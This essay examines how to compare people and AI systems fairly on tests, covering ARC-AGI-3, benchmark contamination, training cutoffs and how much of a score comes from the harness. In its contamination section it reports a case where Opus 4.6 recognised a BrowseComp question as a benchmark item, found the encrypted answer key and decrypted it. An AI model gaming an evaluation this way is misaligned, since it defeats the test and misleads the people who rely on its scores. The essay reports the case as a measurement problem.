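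Prior knowledge explained only part of the gap between people and the program. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program needed about 4 million. Redrawing that game raised the number for people to 6,500 and left the program's roughly unchanged, so the ratio fell from about 1,300 to about 600. In the redrawn version, people still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left.

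### Checking that people start from nothing

Removing familiar cues doesn't guarantee that a task is new, so researchers should also check how people perform at the start. Huber, Mast and Wichmann did this in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* (2024), using computer-generated objects that looked like small organisms. The objects belonged to three families with made-up names, so guessing was right a third of the time. Twelve people saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose a family. They completed six rounds of training on the same 36 pictures with feedback, and after each round they took a test on 51 new pictures without feedback. Six neural networks, already pretrained on everyday photographs, learned from the same 36 pictures.

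The researchers checked each person's first answers and excluded one participant who had started significantly above chance, along with four who showed no clear improvement during training. The remaining seven got 75% of the new pictures right in the last round. At their best, the three older networks averaged 75% and the three newer ones 83%. People and networks gained about the same accuracy per training picture, which counts against the common view that people need far fewer examples than networks. But during learning, the networks did 5 to 26 percentage points better on the training pictures than on new ones, while people did equally well on both.

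The starting check was sensible but weak, because it used only about 12 answers per person. Someone would need about eight right answers to score significantly above chance, and a person who already knew enough to get half the pictures right on average would reach eight only about one time in five. A longer set of questions before any feedback would detect smaller head starts.

Excluding the people who didn't learn is harder to defend. The seven who remained can show how learning proceeds when it succeeds, but their average overstates how well people in general learn the task. A report should give the results with and without the non-learners.

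### Intelligence as efficient learning

These experiments remove prior knowledge or check for it, whereas François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, proposed including it in the measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), he argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can program in the knowledge a task needs, or supply so much practice that every situation resembles one the system has already met. For example, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

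Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into new skill. In simplified form, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

"Priors" here means the part of the solution the system has before it starts to learn the task. "Experience" is the relevant new information it receives while learning. "Generalisation difficulty" is how far the solution must go beyond what was enough during practice. The full definition averages over a stated range of tasks and gives more weight to those that people value.

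Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task that demands the same generalisation from both. The first began with 20% of the solution and the second with 60%, and each got another 20% from practice. Adding prior knowledge and practice gives denominators of 0.4 and 0.8, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task, and there is no general method for finding that length. The formula is more useful as a list of what a fair comparison should account for. Chollet doesn't present it as the only correct definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning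 is a sign of intelligence.

To compare people with machines, Chollet suggests tasks that rely only on "core knowledge", a small set of assumptions that some developmental psychologists think people are born with. It has four parts:

- objects hold together, keep existing and affect each other by contact
- some things are agents that pursue goals
- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted
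- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides

A test built on innate knowledge should avoid words, arrows, pictures of cats, and games such as chess, because people learn about them after birth. Chollet accepts that psychologists haven't settled exactly what is innate. Dubey and colleagues' results partly support this choice, since hiding the objects' locations slowed people more than hiding their identities. Infants seem to have a basic idea of an object by two months, long before they can recognise most objects quickly.

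Chollet also proposes that developers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Taken literally, this would exclude today's language models, which were trained on text about almost every puzzle and game that people have described. Yet the main test based on his theory is now a standard measure of those models.

### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps its games unfamiliar

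The first version of that test, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019. The test taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder set in 2025. In March 2026 it replaced the still pictures with 135 small games, described in its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Each game has several levels, and the first is deliberately easy. Players know which actions are available but not what those actions do or how to win. They have to find out what the objects are, what changes them and what counts as success, and then apply what they have learned to harder levels.

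The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also wrote programs to solve the games, to check whether any two were too much alike. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. To check that nobody could win by luck, the designers simulated players who pressed keys at random. Except in the opening levels, random play was supposed to win no more than one time in 10,000.

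Only 25 of the games are public. The 110 private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so studying the public ones shouldn't help much. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games and keeps the other 55 for its annual competition.

These checks make the games unlike each other and hard to win by accident. They can't show that a game is unlike everything a player or model has encountered before, because nobody has a complete list of what they have encountered.

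### The people who played

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026, reports on 458 members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. Their ages, jobs and education varied. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game solved. Nobody mentioned AI or ARC Prize to the participants. Each person had one attempt at a game and could restart a level but not return to a finished one. ARC Prize had earlier collected results from online players but did not use them for scoring, because some players might have tried a game anonymously before logging in.

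A game qualified if at least two people, out of about ten who tried it, finished every level. Designers revised or dropped games that failed. The foundation tested 414 candidates. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games follows partly from how it chose them, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

All ten people who tried one of the public games solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. Across the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, people finished the game in 145 of the 342 recorded attempts, or 42%. Some of the other attempts might have succeeded with more time, since the organisers prompted players to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30.

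### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 scores players by how many actions they take. An action is anything that affects the game, such as a key press or a click. Thinking costs nothing. For each level that a model finishes, the scorer divides the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squares the result:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 1%. If the model takes 20, the score is 25%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the fifth level has five times the weight of the first.

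The squaring is meant to penalise models that try everything until something works, but it also makes the total easy to misread. A model that finishes every level of every game, but always takes five times as many actions as the human baseline, will score 4%. A model that finishes only the first two levels of each five-level game, just as slowly, will score 0.8%. A reader who sees either figure might assume that the model can hardly play.

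At ARC-AGI-3's launch, the human baseline for each level was the second-best result among about ten first-time players. Critics objected that this was a demanding standard to call "human", and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that people and machines weren't on the same scale. The headline figure of 100% for people was the share of games that someone had solved, while the figure of under 1% for models was an efficiency score.

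In April the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median. It explained that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could prevent a player from matching a very good run, however well they played afterwards. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very good results on most levels could make up for a poor result on one. Together the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

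The new baseline is the median only among people who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 20, 30, 50 and 80 actions. ARC Prize takes the slower of the two middle results, so the baseline is 50. The median of all ten people would be someone who never finished. Leaving out the people who failed makes the human standard harder to beat, especially on the hardest levels. In the public game that two of 14 people solved, only those two finished the last level, so the baseline there is the slower of their results, which is still the second-best of 14.

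### From under 1% to 99.9%

At the launch, the best leading model scored about 0.5%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different results for Astra, both on the 55 private games used to test commercial models.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.5% |
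| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools during a test. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. OpenAI's harness, which the foundation calls a "provider adapter", also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long.

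In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026). The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

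This seems a fair objection if the question is how well a model learns a new game. The people in San Francisco could remember what they had thought a moment earlier. A person who forgot every thought after each key press would probably do badly too.

The organisers held that a truly general system should cope with a new task without special help, as ordinary people do. In their own tests, a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the skill in the first result came from the harness's designers. Keeping a model's reasoning doesn't supply a strategy in that way, and Chollet distinguishes between the two kinds of help. According to Noqta, a technology site, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The foundation now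 publishes both kinds of result.

Readers still need to compare scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with OpenAI's harness, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

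### What "parity" means here

With OpenAI's harness and the most reasoning allowed, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed "human parity" by this measure. The organisers also found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. They had expected people to stay more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

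"Parity" understates how well Astra plays these games. The human baseline excludes everyone who failed a level, and Astra finished nearly everything, while people finished fewer than half of their attempts at the easier public games. OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average tester would score 48% on those public games. Astra scored 62.7% on harder games with the standard harness, so it probably beat the average tester even with its memory restricted. By the same estimate, Sol's 38.3% was about 10 points below the average tester, but a chart that sets the human score at 100% would show a gap of more than 60 points.

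"Parity" is too strong if it means that Astra learns as efficiently as people do. The score counts actions, which are only part of the "experience" in Chollet's formula, and it ignores priors. It leaves out what Astra learned in training and how long Astra thought before each move. People had little reason to save key presses, because they earned $5 for each game solved and had only 90 minutes. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. A fairer test of efficiency would pay people for using fewer actions and tell both sides that actions count.

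People saw the games as coloured pictures, while the models received each grid as text, though ARC Prize says that both received identical information. Astra could also keep written notes, but the human testers had no scratch pad. Some of these differences favour people and others favour the model, and nobody has measured their combined effect.

Neither the organisers nor their critics treat the result as proof of general human-level intelligence. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals that much of life lacks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about neural networks, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) but asked how robust the ability would be elsewhere.

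### Does practice on similar games spoil the test?

A private game can be new to a model that is already familiar with that type of game. A developer could generate thousands of similar games, train a model on them and then test it on one it has never seen. The model might need few actions because it had already practised working out the goal of coloured-grid puzzles that come without instructions.

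Something like this probably happened with the earlier versions. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as plain numbers. Nobody had told the model which number stood for which colour, or that the puzzles came from ARC, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data. Chollet and colleagues think this familiarity helped the model, but say they can't measure by how much or tell whether the developer intended it.

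For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games unlike the public ones and says its official results should cover only models without special preparation. It can refuse a custom harness, but it can't inspect what a company has trained on. Astra's high scores on the private games rule out simple memorisation of the public ones, but they don't show how much of its skill came from practice on games of the same general type.

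People also draw on earlier experience. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked 64 people to think aloud while playing the public games. In 26% of 144 successful attempts, players compared something in the game to something they knew from outside it. One took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. Models with specially designed harnesses drew such comparisons in 22% of their successful attempts, for example to peg solitaire. They also correctly recognised 7% to 11% of the mechanisms before seeing them work, compared with 4% for people. The games therefore make prior knowledge less useful to both people and models, but it still has some value.

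Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how models mistook new games for Tetris, Breakout or Frogger and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Dubey and colleagues had found the same weakness in people. When a game showed a robot and a princess, 30 players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards on the way and collected almost four times as much reward as the players.

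Practice on similar games changes what Astra's score is evidence for, though it doesn't make the score wrong. Someone who wants a system that can handle unfamiliar software may not care whether it learned to explore by practising on thousands of puzzles, as long as the skill carries over. But a test of whether it learns as efficiently as a person has to count that practice. Chollet's formula would count it under priors, which would lower the result.

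Designers can make practice less useful by breaking familiar expectations. Liu and colleagues suggest games whose rules contradict common sense, or in which effects appear only after a delay or when several parts interact. Such games would also be harder for people, so designers would need new human baselines.

Researchers can also measure the effect of practice. People in the San Francisco study completed about nine games in a session, so by the last one they had practised on about eight others. If the order of the games varied enough between sessions, the organisers could compare people's results on the same game when it came first and when it came ninth. Developers could measure the effect in models by training copies of one model on different numbers of similar games and testing each copy on the private set. If a few hundred practice games raised the score sharply, a high score would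 be weak evidence of an ability to learn unfamiliar things.

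## Checking whether either side has seen the test before

ARC-AGI-3's designers kept 110 games private, but they couldn't tell how much models had practised on similar ones. Most tests are less protected, because their questions are on the public web, often with the answers.

### How answers reach models

The simplest way a model can see a test in advance is through a copy in its training data. Someone posts a benchmark online, a program that gathers web pages for training collects it, and the model learns from the questions and answers, possibly without the developer ever knowing.

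Training on paraphrased test questions can help a model as much as training on exact copies. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a small open model on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4, a far larger model, on several benchmarks, including MMLU.

A model may also have practised on questions of the same type. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, Mitchell lists this separately from copying, because the model may rely on patterns it learned from similar items without having seen the test itself. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). On MMLU and school mathematics, newer models did better than older ones trained with similar amounts of computation. When the researchers gave every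 model the same extra training on relevant tasks, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared, which suggests that most of it had come from practice.

Models that can search the web may find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Ziwen Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that search agents found copies of the benchmark with answers for about 3% of questions. When the researchers blocked the website that hosted the copies, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

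Encrypting a test's answers doesn't always keep a model from reading them. In March 2026, Anthropic described a case in which its model Opus 4.6 couldn't find the answer to a question in BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model inferred that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the encrypted answer key and wrote a program to decrypt it. It did this on only two of 1,266 questions, so its score barely changed, but a more persistent model might do it more often.

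### How answers reach people

People can score higher the second time they take a test, even if nobody tells them the answers. In 2007, John Hausknecht and colleagues combined studies of more than 130,000 people who had retaken tests of cognitive ability. On average, scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 points on an IQ scale. The gains were larger when people got the same questions again and when they had coaching between tests. So it matters that ARC-AGI-3's human testers had only one attempt at each game.

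Candidates also pass questions on to later test takers. In 2002, the organisation that runs the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study, withdrew the exam's computer version in several Asian countries because test takers had memorised questions and posted them online. People who provide the human baseline for a public benchmark may also have seen its questions before. Crowdworkers may have met them in an earlier study, and specialists may have helped write or review them.

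People and models learn almost everything they know from someone else, so a fair comparison has to allow some preparation. A useful criterion is whether the preparation would help just as much with other questions of the kind the claim covers. Learning how to balance chemical equations is legitimate study because the student can use the same method on next year's equations, while learning that the answer to question 12 is "C" helps only with that question.

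Whether coaching and practice on similar tasks undermine a test depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model can solve school arithmetic problems, a million practice problems count as study. The same practice would undermine a test of whether the model can learn an unfamiliar kind of problem.

### Text overlap

A developer can search the training data for passages from the test. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each test question and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data.

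Searching a model's training data for text from the test catches exact copies but misses paraphrases, translations and questions posted as images. It can also raise false alarms. For example, the training data may contain a newspaper article quoted in a reading test but not the questions about it. Usually only the developer can run the search.

Outsiders can instead ask the model to recite the test. If it completes a long question word for word from the first few words, it has almost certainly seen that question. If it can't, it may still have seen the question, because a model can learn enough from a question to answer it without being able to repeat it.

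### Before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have trained on a question written after its training data ended, so testers can compare its scores on questions from before and after that date. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, the programmer Horace He gave it easy problems from the contest site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

A gap that large is hard to put down to chance, but smaller gaps are ambiguous. Contest organisers may have made the later problems harder, or those problems may involve newer software that wasn't in the model's training data. Developers also keep training models after the cutoff for the main body of data, so a model may have seen problems released after its published cutoff.

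Questions on a recent test may not be new. In February 2025, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos searched the web for problems from that month's AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, and found that near-identical versions of some had been online for years. Someone who checked only the dates would have counted those problems as unseen.

### Fresh questions that match the old ones

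Writing new questions to the same specification gives a cleaner comparison. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). GSM1k has 1,205 word problems modelled on GSM8K, a public set from 2021 that nearly every developer was using. People wrote all the new problems without help from language models, and the team matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer.

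The team also used people to check whether the new problems matched the old ones. Given four old problems and one new one, people who had not written any of them picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People working against the clock completed about as many problems from one set as from the other.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and some model families scored lower at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems tended to drop more, as expected if they had been exposed to those problems, although the relationship was only moderate. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many of the new problems, so they had real skill, although exposure had raised their scores on the old ones.

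Testing people on both sets also lets researchers estimate the size of the inflation. Suppose a model scores 90% on the public questions and 80% on fresh ones, while people who have seen neither set score 70% and 68%:

(90 − 80) − (70 − 68) = 8 points

People score 2 points lower on the fresh questions than on the original ones, and the model scores 10 points lower, so about 8 points of the model's drop may come from prior exposure. The model still leads people on the fresh questions, but by 12 points instead of 20.

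The calculation assumes that the new questions are equally harder for both sides, but they may not be. Larger numbers slow people down more than they slow a model, while an unusual turn of phrase might confuse only the model. "Equally" can also be defined in more than one way. People's errors rose from 30% to 32%, an increase of about one-fifteenth. If the model's errors had risen in the same proportion, they would have gone from 10% to 10.7%, and exposure would account for more than 9 of the 10 points.

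One way to test the assumption is to give both sets to a model that finished training before anyone published the old questions. If that model also scores 10 points lower on the new set, the new questions are harder for models. The sets must also be large enough. With 100 questions in each, the original model's 10-point drop has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could be chance. With 1,000 in each, the margin is about 3 points.

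### Altered questions

Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8K problems into templates that a computer could fill with different names and numbers. Scores generally fell when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the fruit in a problem was smaller than average, lowered some models' scores by as much as 65%.

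Changing only the numbers in a question tests exposure better than adding an irrelevant remark, which also tests whether the model gets distracted. Ullman's altered false-belief stories had the same problem, because a transparent bag required an extra inference. A model that fails an altered question may have memorised the original, or the new version may be harder. Researchers can't tell which unless people also take both versions.

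Altering test questions can also fail to reveal earlier exposure. A model that has memorised the steps of a worked solution can apply them to new numbers and get the right answer, yet it might fail a problem that needs different steps.

### Held-out tests

Keeping the questions private should prevent prior exposure rather than detect it. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results. The audit matters because outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes.

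Even a private test can reach the company whose model is being tested. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it, which could keep them. A company may also get access to a test by funding it. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI, and in January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them and that it was holding back some problems to check. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but mathematicians who wrote problems for the test complained that they hadn't known about the arrangement.

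Private questions also wear out, because developers learn something from every score, even if they never see a question.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

The most consequential case of exposure so far involves SWE-bench Verified, a test built from 500 real bug reports from public software projects. The model gets a report and the program's code and writes a fix, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after software engineers removed problems that seemed unfair, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

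In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%), mostly because the hidden tests checked for details that were not in the bug report. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a programmer who worked only from the reports would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

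Faulty tests make exposure more valuable. One task required the fix to use a setting called "edit_only", which nobody could have known from the report. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that this setting had probably been introduced in a particular release of Django, the software being fixed. A human programmer might also know Django's release notes, and for most purposes that would be ordinary professional knowledge, but on this task the notes gave away part of the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and these account for about 6 percentage points of its score.

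OpenAI then looked for exposure directly by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the report for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's reference number. Some of the other examples are weaker evidence. GPT-5.2, for instance, had a hint that described half of the fix. GPT-5 also had the answers and could have leaked them, though a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

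The probe shows that these models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI did not report how many, so we can't tell from the probe how much of the 80.9% came from exposure. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), by Shanchao Liang and colleagues, gives a better idea of the scale. They showed models a bug report without the code and asked which file needed fixing. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified but 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Part of that gap may exist because the benchmark's projects are famous, and models will have read more about them in general.

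OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, because its probe had found much less exposure to it and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI then audited that test too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

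That final figure is suspiciously high. OpenAI's automated review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken. About 4% of all tasks were broken because their tests were too lenient, but in the other 23% or so, a good fix could fail. A model that failed all of those could score at most about 77%, so the top model must have passed some of them through lucky guesses, exposure or mistakes in the audit. Test designers could check for exposure deliberately by including a few questions that nobody could answer without having seen the answer key.

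### Models that stop at a chosen date

Researchers can also control exposure by training a model only on text from before a certain year. They can then test it on anything people discovered later. But developers have to train such models from scratch, on far less text.

Historians and economists at the universities of Zurich and Cologne built a family of these models, called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. When asked who Adolf Hitler was, the 1913 version described an invented German philosopher. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released a larger model, talkie, in April 2026. They trained it on about 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, less than a fiftieth of the amount used to train Llama 3. For comparison, they also trained an otherwise identical model on modern web text.

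One test was whether talkie could write programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. Given a few examples and many attempts, it solved a handful of simple problems. Most of its solutions were a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. It did much worse than its modern twin, but its few successes are unusually good evidence of learning from examples because, if the cutoff held, its training data could not have included any Python programs.

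Some text from after the cutoff still got into talkie's training data. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and a reprint of an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch such text, but talkie's answers still showed some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and such a judge can pass on modern habits even if its judgments contain no modern facts.

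Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of this kind (Free Press Journal, *It's Soon*, 2026). Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

A system with a 1911 cutoff could draw on special relativity, Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable over a small region, and the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had all of this too, so it counts as prior knowledge and not exposure. The greater risk is that the question can reveal part of the answer. Asking the system to explain gravity as the curvature of space and time supplies the main idea of general relativity. Even a list of puzzling observations is a hint if someone who knows the theory chose them.

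Michael Hla tried a small version of Hassabis's test in 2026 with a model trained on text from before 1900. When given the results of famous experiments, the model sometimes produced correct statements, such as that light comes in definite quantities of energy. Hla considered the model too small for real reasoning, and a correct sentence among many wrong ones falls far short of a theory. Failing Hassabis's test would also be weak evidence about whether a system is human-level, because the only human comparison is one physicist, who needed about eight years and a mathematician's help.

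### The dispute over Anthropic's DNA finding

Real discoveries raise the same question, but no test designer controls what each side knows. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its Claude models had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. In viruses that infect bacteria, they found a known type of enzyme beside a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced repeats. Nobody yet knows what this system does, but it interested biologists because CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, was also first noticed as an odd repeat in DNA.

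Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that a team there had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), drawing on New York Times reporting, the team regularly used Claude to write code and draft papers, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

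Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) recounts that Mestre later told CNN that Claude's result was "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more plausible that Anthropic's search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the company implied. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he has nevertheless stopped using Claude.

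Even if the Copenhagen team was first, Claude may have learned nothing from them. Anthropic's best evidence that Claude worked independently is in the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The agents' records show that Claude noticed the repeats while examining the DNA itself, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is evidence against simple recitation, but something in training could still have made this enzyme look more promising than the thousands of others.

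The people involved could also have supplied knowledge. Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes to search, and most of the report's six authors are experienced molecular biologists. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". If so, the scientists may have drawn on unpublished knowledge that circulated among specialists when they chose where to look.

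An outside auditor with access to the training data could search it for the team's drafts, their DNA sequences and the nickname "jumbotron". The nickname is useful because the team invented it, though it won't work as a test for future models because it has appeared in news coverage. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training data ended before 2022, when Mestre first came across the enzymes. If that model found the repeats, exposure to the team's work could not explain it. If it missed them, that might only be because it is a weaker model.

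## Matching instructions, tools, time and cost

Even when neither the people nor the AI system has seen a test before, they can take it under very different conditions. One side may have a search engine and a week, while the other has only its memory and ten minutes.

Suppose a firm wants to compare two bookkeepers. It could give both the same ledger and calculator and one hour, which would show who is better at working through a ledger. If it wants to know whom to hire, it could instead let each do a month's accounts at their own desk, with their usual software, and then compare the errors and the bills.

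Designers who compare people with AI systems can reasonably give both sides identical conditions or let each work under its normal ones. Identical conditions support a claim about ability, because they rule out a difference in tools or time as the cause of a gap. Letting each side work as it normally does supports a claim about results, such as which side produces better work for the money, whatever the reason. Comparisons often go wrong when one side works much as usual while the other lacks things it normally relies on.

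### How much of the score belongs to the harness

Burnell and colleagues want the people in their sample to get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. They argue that the system tested should be the whole product, meaning the model together with its built-in instructions, its tools and any other models it calls. Companies often don't disclose how these parts work, it may be impossible to separate them, and a score for the model alone would be of little use in judging how the product performs in use.

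They also raise an objection to their own proposal. If the harness counts as part of the system, a better harness makes the same model look more intelligent, which is like concluding that a calculator made a person more intelligent. Tools can also change what a test measures. A system that can search the internet doesn't need to remember historical events, so a test meant to measure its memory of them measures how well it searches instead.

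The harness can account for a large part of the score, as GPT-6 Astra's results of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games showed. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models build AI agents for businesses. GPT-5.5 scored 33.3% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but only 11.9% in the researchers' harness. The gap was much smaller for Opus 5, which scored 59.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 55.7% in the researchers' harness. The companies' harnesses were not held to the researchers' limits, so bigger budgets may explain some of the difference. Budgets don't always explain such gaps, though. In *AutoPILOT* (2026), a harness for playing video games stayed far ahead of a rival even after its designers relaxed the limits on time, steps and model calls for both.

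It is therefore more accurate to attribute the 33.3% score to "GPT-5.5 in Codex" than to GPT-5.5 alone. Anyone making a claim about the model itself should test it in at least two harnesses and report each score.

Giving people the same tools as the model doesn't guarantee equal help, because a model can read fifty search results in the time a person takes to read one. Giving both the same instructions doesn't guarantee it either. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked AI systems for medical advice with and without a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations. The prompt improved the advice from general-purpose models but worsened the advice from specialised clinical tools. A designer who uses a single wording may therefore favour one side unintentionally, and a small pilot with both sides would show this.

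### Doctors without books

In June 2025, Microsoft announced that its system MAI-DxO had diagnosed difficult cases more than four times as accurately as experienced physicians. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The physician or AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. One language model answers the questions from the case file, and another marks the diagnosis.

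MAI-DxO is a harness in which a single model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who objects to wasteful tests. It performed best with OpenAI's o3.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
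| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

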